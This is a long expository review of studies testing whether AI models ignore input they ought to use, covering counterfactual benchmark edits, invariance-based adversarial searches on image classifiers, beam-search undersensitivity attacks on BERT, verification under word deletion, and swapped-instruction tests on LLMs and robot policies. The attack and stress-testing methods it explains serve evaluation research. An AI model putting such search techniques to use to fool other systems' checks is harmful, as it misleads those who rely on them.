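Models do much better when an edit changes only the numbers. In *GeoLaux*, Fu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) collected 2,186 geometry problems from Chinese school entrance exams. To check for memorised answers, they changed the numbers in some of the shorter problems and retested five models. Gemini 2.5 Pro got the final answer right on 97.6% of the shortest problems both before and after the change. On problems that took five to eight steps, its accuracy fell from 95.4% to 94.4%. The models gave the original problem's answer in no more than 2.5% of cases, and two never did.

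One likely reason is that new numbers leave the method unchanged. A model that has memorised how to solve a type of geometry problem can apply the same steps and get the new answer. But swapping "max" for "min" or filling a jug in advance makes the memorised method wrong. The three studies used different models and tasks, so this explanation needs a direct test.

*MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) keeps simple arithmetic problems but changes the rules. In one version, "+" means multiplication. Qwen2.5 72B answered correctly 81.7% of the time when the prompt explained the new rule, but only 51.3% of the time when it had to work out the rule from 512 solved examples. GPT-5, a newer model, was far better at giving up ordinary arithmetic, reaching 87.7% when it too had to work out the rule from examples.

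A wrong answer here doesn't always mean the model ignored the examples, because it may have tried to find the rule and failed. O'Brien and colleagues report that when models saw few examples, the main problem was falling back on standard arithmetic. With more examples, models increasingly made new kinds of mistakes as they tried to apply the changed rules.

### Removing and reversing the same evidence

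Cancer researchers have used both removal tests and answer-changing edits on the same documents. In *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, Windisch, Koechli and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 reports of 250 cancer trials and asked whether each trial had met its main goal.

For the removal test, the researchers cut the input down to the title, and then to the DOI, a code that identifies a published article. For the reversal test, they rewrote the reported outcome so that a successful trial became unsuccessful or vice versa. They then added the real DOI to the reversed version to see whether models would then give the true result.

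| What the model received | Accuracy across the three models |
|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 96–97% |
| Title only | 79–88% |
| DOI only | 63–67% |
| Title and abstract with reversed outcome | 96–99% |
| Reversed outcome plus the real DOI | 95–99% |

For the last two rows, the correct answer is the reversed one.

A tester who saw only the removal results might suspect that the models hardly needed the abstract. Some titles state the outcome, and a model may remember a famous trial. Even with only the DOI, the models scored slightly above the 58.4% they would get by always answering "successful". This doesn't prove that they remembered particular trials, because a DOI can also reveal the journal and year.

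The reversal test showed that the models followed the abstract when they had it. GPT-5.2 was right on 96% of the original reports and 99% of the reversed ones, so it was right on both versions of at least 95% of trials. The same calculation gives at least 90% for the other two models, even if their few badly formatted answers count as wrong. The removal test measured how well the models could guess without the abstract, much as hypothesis-only classifiers measure how well a label can be predicted from one sentence alone.

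Adding the real DOI barely changed GPT-5.2's accuracy and lowered that of the other two models by about one point. Prior knowledge can therefore override the text, but it rarely did in this test.

These pair scores are far above the best medication score of 48.3%, probably because the task is easier. The abstracts state the outcome directly, whereas the medication questions require a model to know a rule and decide whether it applies. Windisch and colleagues also changed both the results and the conclusions in all 250 abstracts, so no obvious copy of the old outcome remained.

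The cancer-drug study also found that models respond better when the prompt states the evidence explicitly. When Ashrafi and Daneshjou added the database's evidence to the prompt, strong recommendations of drugs in resistant cases fell from as much as 22.8% to between 0.3% and 3.5%. The models still endorsed between 6.1% and 23.1% of these drugs, mostly as options that doctors could consider.

### When a model writes the edits

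Writing good edits by hand takes time, so testers often ask a language model to do it. Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) show in *Beyond Accuracy* how often this can go wrong. They gave six models 150 medical exam questions each. For every question, the model had to make the smallest realistic change that would make a particular wrong option correct, then answer the edited question.

One successful edit involved heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The dose depends on body weight, and the correct answer for a 50 kg patient was 1,500 units. MedGemma-27B changed the weight to 100 kg, which doubled the dose to 3,000 units, the option the edit was meant to make correct. In an unsuccessful edit, GPT-4o mini changed the patient in a question about bowel disease from male to female, which left the correct answer unchanged.

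Only 228 of the 900 attempts, or 25.3%, met the researchers' criteria:

| Result | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Valid edit | 228 |
| Answer did not change | 385 |
| Edit changed too much | 175 |
| Edit merely stated the new answer | 104 |
| Unreadable format | 8 |

Models that answered questions well didn't always edit them well. A DeepSeek model answered 81.6% of the original questions correctly but wrote valid edits in only 10.0% of its attempts. MedGemma-27B was the best at both, answering 87.1% correctly and writing valid edits in 63.3% of its attempts. Part of the difficulty was that the target was the first option that differed from the model's original answer, and for some questions no small change could have made that option correct.

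The largest group of failures is hard to interpret because the same model wrote the edit and answered the edited question. In some of those 385 attempts, the edit may have changed the right answer without the model noticing, which would make them omission failures rather than bad edits. A "valid" edit could also be wrong if the model made the same medical mistake when writing and answering. Language models judged whether the edits were realistic, and no doctor checked them. The 25.3% therefore measures how often models passed this test, not how often the edits really changed the correct answer.

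Bad edits can make a good model look insensitive. Suppose that a share *v* of the edits really change the right answer, and that the model correctly keeps its answer for all the others. If its answer stays the same in a share *m* of all pairs, its true omission rate on the valid edits is

f = (m − (1 − v)) / v

Suppose a model gives the same answer after 40% of edits, including every edit that leaves the correct answer unchanged. If 80% of the edits change the correct answer, the model wrongly ignores 25% of those. If only 60% do, it wrongly ignores none.

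Even edits generated by a fixed program can leave the correct answer unchanged. O'Brien and colleagues found that the ordinary answer was still correct for about 20% of their altered arithmetic problems. For instance, if "+" means multiplication, 2 + 2 is still 4. The share was zero when the rule made every result negative, but 65% when it rotated the digits of each number. Models that had seen neither the new rule nor any examples scored up to 19.8%, almost entirely because of these coincidences. On the other problems, no model scored above 0.4%.

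A tester can catch edits that fail to change the correct answer by working out the new answer before running the model. A short calculation is enough for arithmetic or a heparin dose. For a diagnosis, the tester needs experts to judge the edited case without seeing the model's answer. Otherwise, when the model's answer stays the same, the tester can't tell whether the edit failed or the model ignored a good edit.

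## Searching for changes the model does not notice

Most of the tests so far begin with a factor that someone chose, so they can find only the omissions that someone thought to look for. A search works the other way round. It keeps the model's output fixed and looks for the largest change in meaning that leaves it the same. With x for the original input, x* for the altered one and f for the model, the task is to

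maximise the change in meaning from x to x*, subject to f(x*) = f(x)

The result is an omission failure if o(x*) ≠ o(x), where o(x) is the right answer for x, usually according to a person.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that must decide whether a point with 500 coordinates lies on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3. The classifier calculates the point's distance from the centre but leaves out ten coordinates. It is almost always right on random test points, because those ten normally contribute only about 2% of the squared distance. A search that starts from a point on the inner sphere can keep the other 490 coordinates fixed and increase these ten until the point reaches the outer sphere, and the classifier will still answer "inner". The same search fails if it starts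 on the outer sphere, so whether a search finds the omission can depend on where it starts.

No formula measures the meaning of a photograph or a question, so search methods need a substitute, such as pixel distance, a second picture to aim for or a list of replacement words, and people often have to check the result. The search also needs a further limit, because otherwise it can succeed by finding nothing more than an ordinary error. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, point out that if a classifier mistakes a single handwritten 3 for an 8, that 3 solves the search problem for every 8 the classifier labels correctly.

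### Giving one picture another picture's scores

An ordinary image classifier discards information at each layer, so a researcher can't work back from its output to the picture. In their 2018 paper, Jacobsen and colleagues built a network that discards nothing until its last step. It turns a picture's pixel values into an equally long list of numbers, and it can run backwards to turn such a list into a picture. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, 1,000 of the numbers are the category scores and the classifier ignores the rest. Its error rate was 29.5%, close to the 30.4% of ResNet-18, a standard network.

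The researchers combined the scores from picture A with the numbers the network ignored when classifying picture B, then ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like B, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities as A for all 1,000 categories. They could combine almost any content with any set of scores. An approximate version of the method had the same effect on ResNet-152, an ordinary network, so the invertible design wasn't the cause.

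As Jacobsen and colleagues point out, the new picture can count as either kind of error. Compared with A, it is an omission failure, because the content changed and the output didn't. Compared with B, it shows spurious sensitivity, because the picture still looks like B but the output has changed. This limits what the experiment shows about omission, because a network that labels the original B correctly does use B's content, but in the new picture patterns that people barely notice outweigh it.

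The researchers found more direct evidence of omission when they tested their explanation of the problem. Networks usually learn by minimising *cross-entropy*, a penalty that grows as the probability they give the right label falls. Once one feature predicts the label, using a second feature that carries the same information does little to reduce the penalty. The researchers added a single pixel to each picture of a handwritten digit, and the pixel's position revealed the digit. A ResNet made no errors on the training pictures, but when the researchers removed the pixel, it got 73.8% of the digits wrong because it had not learned to rely on the digits themselves.

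Jacobsen and colleagues then added a second classifier, which tried to predict the label from the ignored numbers, and trained the main network to make that classifier fail. This pushes information about the label into the scores. The invertible network's error rate without the pixel fell from 57.1% to 34.7%. In a harder version, where the background texture revealed the digit, it fell from 73.7% to 60.0%. The paper highlights a larger improvement of about 38 percentage points, but that figure compares the new method with a ResNet, so part of it comes from the change of network.

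### When training for robustness goes too far

An *adversarial example* usually means an input that has been changed too slightly to affect the right answer, but enough to change the model's answer. A common defence is to train the model to keep its answer the same for every input within a fixed distance of a training example, a region called a *ball*.

The kidney rule from the beginning requires a lower dose when creatinine clearance is below 30 mL/min. Suppose a dosing model learns to keep its answer when clearance changes by up to 25 mL/min. For a patient with a clearance of 52, that range runs from 27 to 77, so the model is wrong between 27 and 30. A limit of 20 would be safe for this patient but not for one whose clearance is 40, because the range would then extend down to 20.

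The problem is worse with pictures, because pixel distance is a poor guide to meaning. Tramèr and colleagues changed a photograph of a goldfinch in two ways that were equally large in pixel distance. One replaced the bird with a pineapple, and the other added noise that people can't see. Any limit on pixel distance that allows the noise therefore also allows the pineapple. They prove that constructing a distance measure that always agrees with human labels is as hard as solving the classification task itself.

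They tested the idea on MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits. For each digit, a program searched for the most similar training picture with a different label, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of size. It then changed the original to look more like that picture, within a fixed limit. Forty people labelled the results. When the program kept the number of changed pixels low, typically about 25 of 784, people gave 55% of the 100 pictures a new label. When each pixel could change by at most 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, they gave 37% a new label. One of the researchers also changed 50 pictures by hand under this second limit, and 88% of those got a new label.

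The table shows how often classifiers agreed with people on automatically generated images whose true label had changed. Each classifier agreed with people on 99% of unaltered digits.

| Allowed change | Undefended classifier | Five defended classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Few pixels | 80% | 27–58% |
| Each pixel by up to 0.3 | 33% | 0–19% |
| Each pixel by up to 0.4 | 51% | 8–27% |

The 2019 paper by Jacobsen and colleagues reported 54% for the undefended classifier in the first row, slightly below two of the defended ones, so the evidence for a trade-off comes mainly from the 2020 results. The most convincing of these come from a series of classifiers trained with balls of different sizes. As the radius grew, the classifiers became more robust to ordinary adversarial examples but agreed less with people on the altered digits.

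One defended classifier came with a proof that it would match the test labels on at least 87% of digits, even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4. On 100 automatically altered digits, it matched the original labels 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. It agreed with people on only 12% of the hand-altered digits. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the original label remains right for every image within the 0.4 limit.

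Such a classifier can still score well on ordinary test digits because the data contain crude features that survive large changes. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8. Training on rotated and shifted digits made the classifiers agree with people more often, but those trained with large perturbation balls still did worse than the undefended one.

### Level sets

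A *level set* contains all the inputs for which a model has the same confidence in a particular class. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to use an ordinary network to move through a level set from one picture towards another.

At each step, they calculate the gradient g, the direction in which a small change to the picture affects the model's loss, and hence its confidence, most quickly. They also calculate Δ, the difference between the target picture and the current one. Moving straight along Δ would usually lower the confidence, so they remove the part of Δ that lies along g:

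step = η [Δ − g (g · Δ) / ‖g‖²]

η sets the size of the step. If Δ is (3, 4) and g is (0, 1), the step points along (3, 0), and to a first approximation the confidence stays the same. This restriction removes one of the two independent directions in a two-pixel picture, but only one of 150,000 in a picture with 150,000 numbers. A small correction after each step pushes the confidence back up, and the search stops if the confidence falls too far.

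The search started from a photograph of a goose and reached a picture that people see as a Scottish terrier, while ResNet-50 remained very confident that it showed a goose. The researchers repeated this with about 1,000 starting pictures and five targets for each. The final pictures were almost identical to the targets, typically differing by 0.008 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

The final picture is so close to an ordinary terrier photograph that it is also an adversarial example for the terrier. The new finding is that any blend of the goose and the final picture kept a high goose confidence, 0.96 on average. In an ordinary attack, a barely visible change makes the model classify a picture of something else as a goose. When the researchers blended such pictures with real members of the class, the confidence usually fell almost to zero somewhere between the two.

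Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that training against adversarial examples makes this insensitivity worse, but their evidence is mixed. They blended each starting picture with two of its final pictures in varying proportions and measured the average confidence in the original class. After such training, this average rose from 0.56 to 0.83 for ResNet-50 but fell from 0.68 to 0.59 for DeiT-S, a vision transformer. In both networks, the training also left the final pictures further from their targets, and with DeiT-S, traces of the starting picture remained visible.

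### Model metamers

Vision scientists call two lights metamers if they contain different mixtures of wavelengths but look identical to people. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for neural networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They adjusted random noise until the activity it produced at one stage of the network matched that produced by a natural picture or sound. In the networks they used, each stage depends only on the one before, so all later stages matched too. They accepted a metamer only if the network gave it the same label as the natural input and the match between the two was far better than between random pairs of natural inputs.

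People then sorted the pictures into 16 categories. For all ten standard vision networks, people could often recognise metamers matched at early stages, but their accuracy fell towards chance at the latest stages, where many metamers looked like noise. Recognition fell similarly for two speech networks, where people had to identify a word from 793 options. Networks trained without labels also produced unrecognisable metamers, so cross-entropy training can't be the only cause.

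Much of the mismatch seems specific to each network, since metamers that other networks recognised were also easier for people to recognise. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) builds on this by matching one picture to several networks in turn, which can produce natural-looking metamers even at late stages. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) extends the method to networks that process graphs.

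Training against adversarial examples made metamers more recognisable. This is compatible with the MNIST results because the two studies used different tests, and a network can improve on one while getting worse on the other. Tramèr and colleagues studied final labels and small changes to real digits, while Feather and colleagues matched internal activity and let the input change without limit.

Metamers that look like noise are also weak evidence that a model ignores something it should use. A classifier with 1,000 categories has to choose one of them even when the picture shows nothing recognisable, much as the reading model had to answer "did practice Super". Tramèr and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that people assign the altered input to a different class, not just fail to recognise it.

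A search can also find invariances that a model ought to have. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) look for pictures that differ as much as possible from a reference picture but produce as similar a response as possible in one unit of the network, such as its "cup" output. Their program generates a batch of pictures, keeps those that best combine the two goals, and varies them. It needs no gradients, so it can work on a system whose workings are hidden.

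Maximising the difference in pixels for ResNet-50 mostly changed brightness and contrast, while maximising it at later stages changed texture and pose. A cup in another pose is still a cup, so a person has to judge whether these results are failures. The responses were also only roughly constant, falling by 34% on average in a test on 77 units of a network trained for robustness.

### Undersensitivity attacks on reading models

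Words can't be changed gradually, as pixels can, but a program can replace them and test the effect. Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, searched for altered questions that a model still answered the same way. They used BERT trained on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, so the model had learned to reply "no answer" when the passage didn't contain one.

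In one example, the question was what Fort Caroline was renamed after the Spanish attack. BERT correctly answered "San Mateo" with 98% confidence. After the search replaced relevant information with irrelevant words, the passage no longer answered the question, but BERT still gave the same answer with 99% confidence.

The program made two kinds of replacement. It swapped a word for another of the same grammatical type, such as one past-tense verb for another, or it swapped a name for another of the same kind, such as the United States for Tuvalu. The search then worked as follows:

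1. Try up to η random replacements for each question under consideration.
2. Stop if the model gives its original answer with a higher probability than it gave for the original question.
3. Otherwise, keep the five altered questions with the highest probability for that answer and repeat, for up to ρ rounds.

This is a *beam search* with a width of five. It runs the model at most 5 × ρ × η times, or 5 × 1 × 32 = 160 times for the smallest search. With word swaps, the smallest search succeeded on more than 60% of questions, and larger searches reached 95%. With name swaps, success rose from 34% with the smallest search to 55% with six rounds of 256 replacements.

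Requiring confidence to rise is strict, because a model that keeps its answer with slightly lower confidence has also failed. But many successful attacks were flawed. Welbl and colleagues inspected 100 of each type and found that only 51% of the word swaps were valid, meaning that the new question made sense and had a different answer or none. Another 24% made no sense, 15% still had the same right answer, and the rest were ungrammatical. Of the name swaps, 84% were valid. Multiplying the highest success rates by these shares suggests that the search found valid attacks for 48% of questions with word swaps and 46% with name swaps, which removes most of the apparent difference between the two methods. Both figures are probably too low, because the search stopped at its first success and might have found a valid attack if it had continued.

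The search success rates are also worst-case figures. Suppose a model wrongly becomes more confident after 2% of swaps. If the swaps are independent, trying 160 per question will find at least one failure for 96% of questions. A success rate therefore measures the share of questions with at least one failure, which can be much higher than the share of typical changes the model ignores. The same search succeeded on 54.7% of questions for BERT and 34.5% for RoBERTa, a stronger model.

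Welbl and colleagues tried two defences that trained BERT to reply "no answer" to questions with swapped names. One chose the swaps at random, and the other searched for swaps that fooled the current model. The table shows how often name-swap attacks succeeded after this training.

| Replacements tried per question in each round | Standard training | Random swaps | Searched swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
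| 32 | 44.0% | 4.5% | 11.0% |
| 256 | 54.7% | 18.9% | 28.3% |

Random swaps worked better, but a tester who used only the smaller search would have overestimated how well they worked. Both defences also helped against names that were not in the training swaps.

The overall score on ordinary questions stayed at 76.5 out of 100 with random swaps, but the score on answerable questions fell from 77.1 to 72.2, while the score on unanswerable ones rose from 76.0 to 80.7. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model replying "no answer" more often.

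Another experiment suggests that the model also learned to use the question better. The researchers trained models on passages with only one possible answer of the right type, such as a single number, then tested them on passages with several. A model trained this way can learn to pick the only number without reading the rest of the question, which fails when the passage contains several numbers. Adding random swaps to the training raised the score on number questions from 48.0 to 58.9. Every test question had an answer, so replying "no answer" more often couldn't have produced that gain.

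### Searches on newer models

*Blind Spot Navigation* (2025) uses automated search to find things in pictures that make vision-language models fail. A language model writes descriptions, an image generator turns them into pictures, and the vision-language model performs a task on them. The results guide the next round of descriptions. The search looks for any kind of failure. To find changes that the model wrongly ignores, it would also need to check that the model's answer stays the same after a change that should alter it.

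*Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs* (2025) includes a search closer to that of Welbl and colleagues. The search replaces a prompt with a string of tokens that makes the same continuation more likely. In one example, a story about two adventurous children continues with a trip to the beach, and the search found a jumble of words and fragments that made this continuation more likely than the real opening did. The jumble has no correct continuation, so this case resembles the noisy metamers.

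Ismailov and Asanova swapped words in programming exercises in ways that changed what a correct program should do. They didn't choose the swaps based on how the tested models responded, so their results cover only those edits, and a search might find worse failures. Rules for prescribing medicine would suit a search on current models well, because a program can vary a patient's details and calculate the right answer each time, so people don't have to check every edit.

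### Proving that no such change exists

A search can miss a failure, but formal verification can rule failures out by covering every allowed change at once. In *Towards Verified Robustness under Text Deletion Interventions*, Welbl, Huang and colleagues (2020) applied it to word deletion in natural language inference. They required that deleting any set of words from the premise never make the model more confident in its prediction.

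A 12-word premise has 4,096 subsets of words, and a 48-word premise has more than 280 trillion. Instead of running them all, the researchers used *interval bound propagation*. For every number inside the network, this method calculates a lower and an upper limit that hold for all deletions, and it carries these limits forward to the output. If the upper limit on the predicted label's probability is no higher than the original probability, no deletion can break the rule.

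Interval arithmetic often gives limits that are too wide. If x lies between 1 and 2, it puts x − x between −1 and 1, although the true result is always 0. A failed proof therefore doesn't mean that a harmful deletion exists.

The researchers tested a small network on SNLI. The last two columns of the table count only examples that the network also labelled correctly.

| Training | Accuracy | Search found no violation | Proof that none exists |
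|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.2% | 3.4% | 2.8% |
| On deletions found by search | 76.1% | 23.8% | 5.5% |
| On the interval limits | 75.5% | 19.3% | 18.4% |

Training on the limits made many more examples provable. On MNLI, a harder dataset, it raised the share of examples proved from 7.8% to 17.4%, but accuracy fell from 60.0% to 45.0%.

For sentences of up to 12 tokens, Welbl and colleagues could check every possible deletion. The network trained on searched deletions satisfied the rule on 31.9% of examples, but the proof method confirmed only 5.1%. The network trained on the limits satisfied it on 20.7%, and the method confirmed 19.3%. So the network with the most proofs did not have the fewest violations. But the proof method took only 3 seconds to check 300 examples, compared with 505 seconds for the beam search and almost 13 hours for a check of up to 200,000 deletions per example.

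The rule is an imperfect test for omissions. Deleting an irrelevant word may slightly raise the model's confidence even when the model has no real fault, and with thousands of possible deletions, this is likely to happen at least once. This may partly explain the very low scores after standard training.

More seriously, a model that never uses the premise satisfies the rule, because deleting premise words does not change its confidence. The hypothesis-only classifier that scored 69% on SNLI would therefore have a verified accuracy of 69%, far above any network in the table. The proofs exclude only models that become more confident as evidence is removed. To also exclude models that ignore the evidence, the rule would have to require confidence to fall when the decisive words are deleted, and someone would have to specify those words.

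The method is also difficult to extend to larger models. Welbl and colleagues expected the limits to widen with each additional layer, which would be a problem even for BERT.

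## Blank, altered and conflicting instructions for language models and robots

A robot that puts the soup in the basket when told to may not have used the instruction. If the soup was the target every time the robot saw that table in training, it could have worked out the task from the camera image alone. A high success rate therefore can't show whether the robot relied on the instruction or the scene.

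Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, trace this problem to the training data for vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. Researchers call such a trained controller a *policy*. A human operator usually demonstrates one task many times in one scene, so a cabinet in the image almost always goes with "open the cabinet". Lian and colleagues describe the result with an inequality:

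I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

Here ℓ is the instruction, a is the action and v is the view. The left side measures how much information the instruction and the action share once the view is known. The right side measures how uncertain the instruction still is once the view is known. If ten instructions are equally likely in a scene, this uncertainty is about 3.3 bits. If each scene has only one instruction, it is zero, and a policy that ignores the text can fit the data as well as one that uses it.

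### Four ways to change an instruction

Suppose a can of soup and a bottle of salad dressing stand beside a basket, and the original instruction is "Put the soup in the basket".

| New instruction | If the robot still moves the soup | If it does something else |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | The scene was enough to suggest the task | It needed some text, or the empty input disrupted it |
| Nonsense, such as "xxx" | The scene was enough to suggest the task | It needed readable text, or the odd input disrupted it |
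| Paraphrase: "Place the soup can in the basket" | It understood the new wording, or ignores all wording | It depends on particular words |
| Different valid instruction: "Put the salad dressing in the basket" | It did not act on the instruction | It followed the instruction if it moves the dressing |

A blank or nonsense instruction has no single right response, so moving the soup is a reasonable guess. A robot that ignores all text passes the paraphrase test, because a paraphrase doesn't change the correct action. Of these tests, only a different valid instruction in the same scene requires a different action, which makes it the only one that distinguishes following the instruction from guessing.

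The new target must be visible and within reach, and the robot must be able to handle it. Even then, a tester should record which object the robot goes for. *InstructMove* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which every scene allows at least two plausible actions but only one fits the instruction. In tasks that involve only picking something up, a policy gets half the points for reaching the right object and half for lifting it. Going to the wrong object suggests that the policy misread or ignored the instruction, while reaching the right one but failing to lift it is a motor control problem. GR00T N1.7, a robot policy from Nvidia, reached the right object relatively often but rarely lifted it, so its final success rate alone would have made it look much worse at following instructions than it was.

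### Language models that keep giving the usual answer

The same kind of test works for language models. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, kept each question fixed and changed only the instruction line. They told models to choose a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, report the opposite of a text's sentiment, or double the answer to a mathematics problem. They tested five sizes of Qwen3.5, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, using three wordings of each instruction.

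A model that can't solve a problem won't give the usual answer, so it may seem to have followed the new instruction. Farajidizaji and Raina therefore count only the questions that a model answers correctly under the ordinary instruction. Their Instruction-Following Failure Rate is the share of these questions on which the model repeats its answer under the new instruction.

| Model size | Science questions: choose a wrong option | Film reviews: give the opposite sentiment | Arithmetic problems: double the answer |
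|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 79.8% | 93.6% | 60.7% |
| 2 billion | 92.1% | 84.1% | 21.5% |
| 4 billion | 36.1% | 36.8% | 19.9% |
| 9 billion | 20.1% | 49.9% | 5.2% |
| 27 billion | 0.5% | 8.6% | 17.7% |

The arithmetic column shows why the restriction matters. The 2-billion-parameter model solved only 5.9% of the problems under the ordinary instruction, or about 11 of 180, and it repeated its answer undoubled on 21.5% of those. Across all the problems, it gave the undoubled answer to only 3.7%, which would suggest near-perfect compliance. The 21.5% is a rough estimate because it is based on so few problems.

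The failure rate removes one kind of inability, but it may still count a model that can't find the right answer and reverse it in a single step. The multiple-choice and sentiment tasks required this because the researchers switched off the model's reasoning mode and read the answer from its first token. A small model may be able to find the answer but not reverse it in the same step. The opposite error is possible in arithmetic, where a model that tries to double the answer and gets it wrong doesn't count as a failure. The failure rate also varied with wording. On financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model's rate averaged 57%, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points across the three wordings.

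*Inverse IFEval* (2025) covers a wider range of unusual requests with 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese. The requests are for responses that rarely appear in training examples, such as code without comments, advice without lists or paragraph breaks, or deliberately wrong answers. Language models marked the responses and, after some tuning, agreed with human experts 98% of the time.

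On the English requests for wrong answers, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 93.9%, GPT-5 75.3% and GPT-4.1 30.8%, while DeepSeek-V3.1 scored zero. Reasoning before answering seems to help. The reasoning version of one large Qwen3 model scored 58.4%, compared with 21.9% for the version without reasoning. But on code without comments, the reasoning version did slightly worse (79.7% against 85.4%). These are 2025 models, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

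The benchmark paper attributes the failures to habits that models learn from tidy, correct training answers. The benchmark has no ordinary version of each question for comparison, so a low score can also mean that the model couldn't do the task. Inability is a less plausible explanation for some requests, since a model that can write working code with comments can presumably leave the comments out.

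Changing the format of the answer options can test whether a model follows an instruction without asking it for a wrong answer. In *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (Lim and Lim, 2025), 20 language models answered the same multiple-choice questions with the options labelled A to D, 1 to 4 or I to IV. The prompt told them to reply with only the label. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, average accuracy was 63.1% with numbers, 42.2% with letters and 32.6% with Roman numerals.

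The models' knowledge can't have changed with the labels, so most of this gap must come from how they responded to the format. Lim and Lim accepted only an exact match with the correct label. A 14-billion-parameter version of Microsoft's Phi-3 scored 63.6% with numbers and 0.0% with letters, far below the 25% expected from guessing. Another control removed the text of the options and left only their labels, so a model could only guess. Average accuracy was 23.3% with numbers but 13.9% with letters and 13.0% with Roman numerals, so many replies weren't valid labels. These replies failed to follow the instruction, but exact matching doesn't distinguish a model that answers "A" instead of "I" from one that gives the right label and adds an explanation.

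### Robots that work without readable instructions

Much of the evidence on robots comes from LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated household tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks have the same instructions, objects and goals as its training tasks. Only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts too small to notice.

When researchers replaced "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with "xxx" or a string of random letters, the robot made almost the same movements. It also reached for the usual spot when they removed the bottle, and it picked up a can of soup that they had put in the bottle's place. These last two cases concern the image more than the instruction, because the robot repeated its movements regardless of what was there. All three are illustrations, so they don't show how often such failures occur.

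In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested robot models with a blank instruction. OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of an open robot model, did about as well as it did with the original instruction on LIBERO-Object, a set of tasks in which the robot puts a grocery item in a basket. When the researchers instead named a different item in the same scene and changed the success criterion to match, the success rate fell almost to zero. In the cases they describe, the robot continued the original task, for example by picking up the alphabet soup when the instruction asked for butter.

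When Fei and colleagues reworded the instructions, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded on 99.0% of the Object tasks but on only 53.2% of those in LIBERO-Goal, where one scene supports ten tasks. The results with swapped instructions suggest that the policy was hardly using language on the Object tasks, so its near-perfect score there is weak evidence that it understood the reworded instructions.

Lian and colleagues went further and trained a policy without any instructions. On 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark, it succeeded 44.6% of the time, against 47.8% for a policy trained with them. On LIBERO the result depended on the set of tasks:

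| LIBERO tasks | With instructions | Without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

On Goal, a policy that can't read the instruction can only guess among ten tasks, and 9.8% is about what guessing would give.

Like the success of a hypothesis-only classifier, these results show only that part of the input is often sufficient for the task. They do not establish Lian and colleagues' conclusion that standard models often ignore language. To support that claim, a tester has to take a policy that was trained with instructions and give it an instruction that conflicts with the scene.

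### When the instruction and the scene disagree

*Cue-conflict* experiments come from the study of human perception, where researchers give people two conflicting sources of information and see which they rely on. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, applied the method to OpenVLA-OFT in 21,350 LIBERO episodes. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) had already introduced swapped instructions in unchanged LIBERO scenes. Xie and Alanwar also compared sets of tasks that need the instruction to different degrees.

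They started each episode from the normal starting position for one task and gave the robot the instruction for a second task that was possible in the same scene. They used six versions of the instruction: the original sentence, a paraphrase, one with 30% of the words deleted, one with only the content words, one with random letters, and an empty string. A program checked the goals of every task and recorded which task the robot completed first. This record is more informative than a success rate because it distinguishes a robot that does the first task from one that fails at both.

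On Goal, OpenVLA-OFT completed the newly instructed task in 97% of episodes, with either the original sentence or a paraphrase. The rate was 74% with only the content words and 67% with deleted words. With random letters or no text, it fell to 10–13%, about what the robot would achieve without following the instruction. In these cases the robot defaulted to one task, such as turning on the stove. With ten tasks and every possible swap, any single default would match the instruction in 10% of episodes.

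On Object, each target has its own arrangement of other items, so the layout identifies the task. OpenVLA-OFT completed the newly instructed task in 0% to 1% of episodes and the scene's usual task in 97% to 100%. Inability can't explain this, because the robot successfully delivered the wrong item rather than trying and failing to deliver the new one.

Xie and Alanwar then tested two more policies, an OpenVLA-OFT model trained on all four sets of tasks and Physical Intelligence's π0.5, which they ran for another 5,400 episodes. In the table, "unreadable text" means random letters or an empty string, and "success" means completing the scene's usual task.

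| Policy | Goal: follows a swapped instruction | Object: follows a swapped instruction | Object: succeeds with unreadable text | Spatial: succeeds with unreadable text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, one set of tasks | 97% | 0–1% | 97–100% | 61–64% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, all four sets | 98% | 0% | 100% | 82–86% |
| π0.5 | 97% | 28% | 62–72% | 76–79% |

Spatial has no swap test because its ten tasks have the same goal and differ only in where the objects start. The second row matters most for the explanation because the same policy followed instructions almost perfectly in one kind of scene and never in the other.

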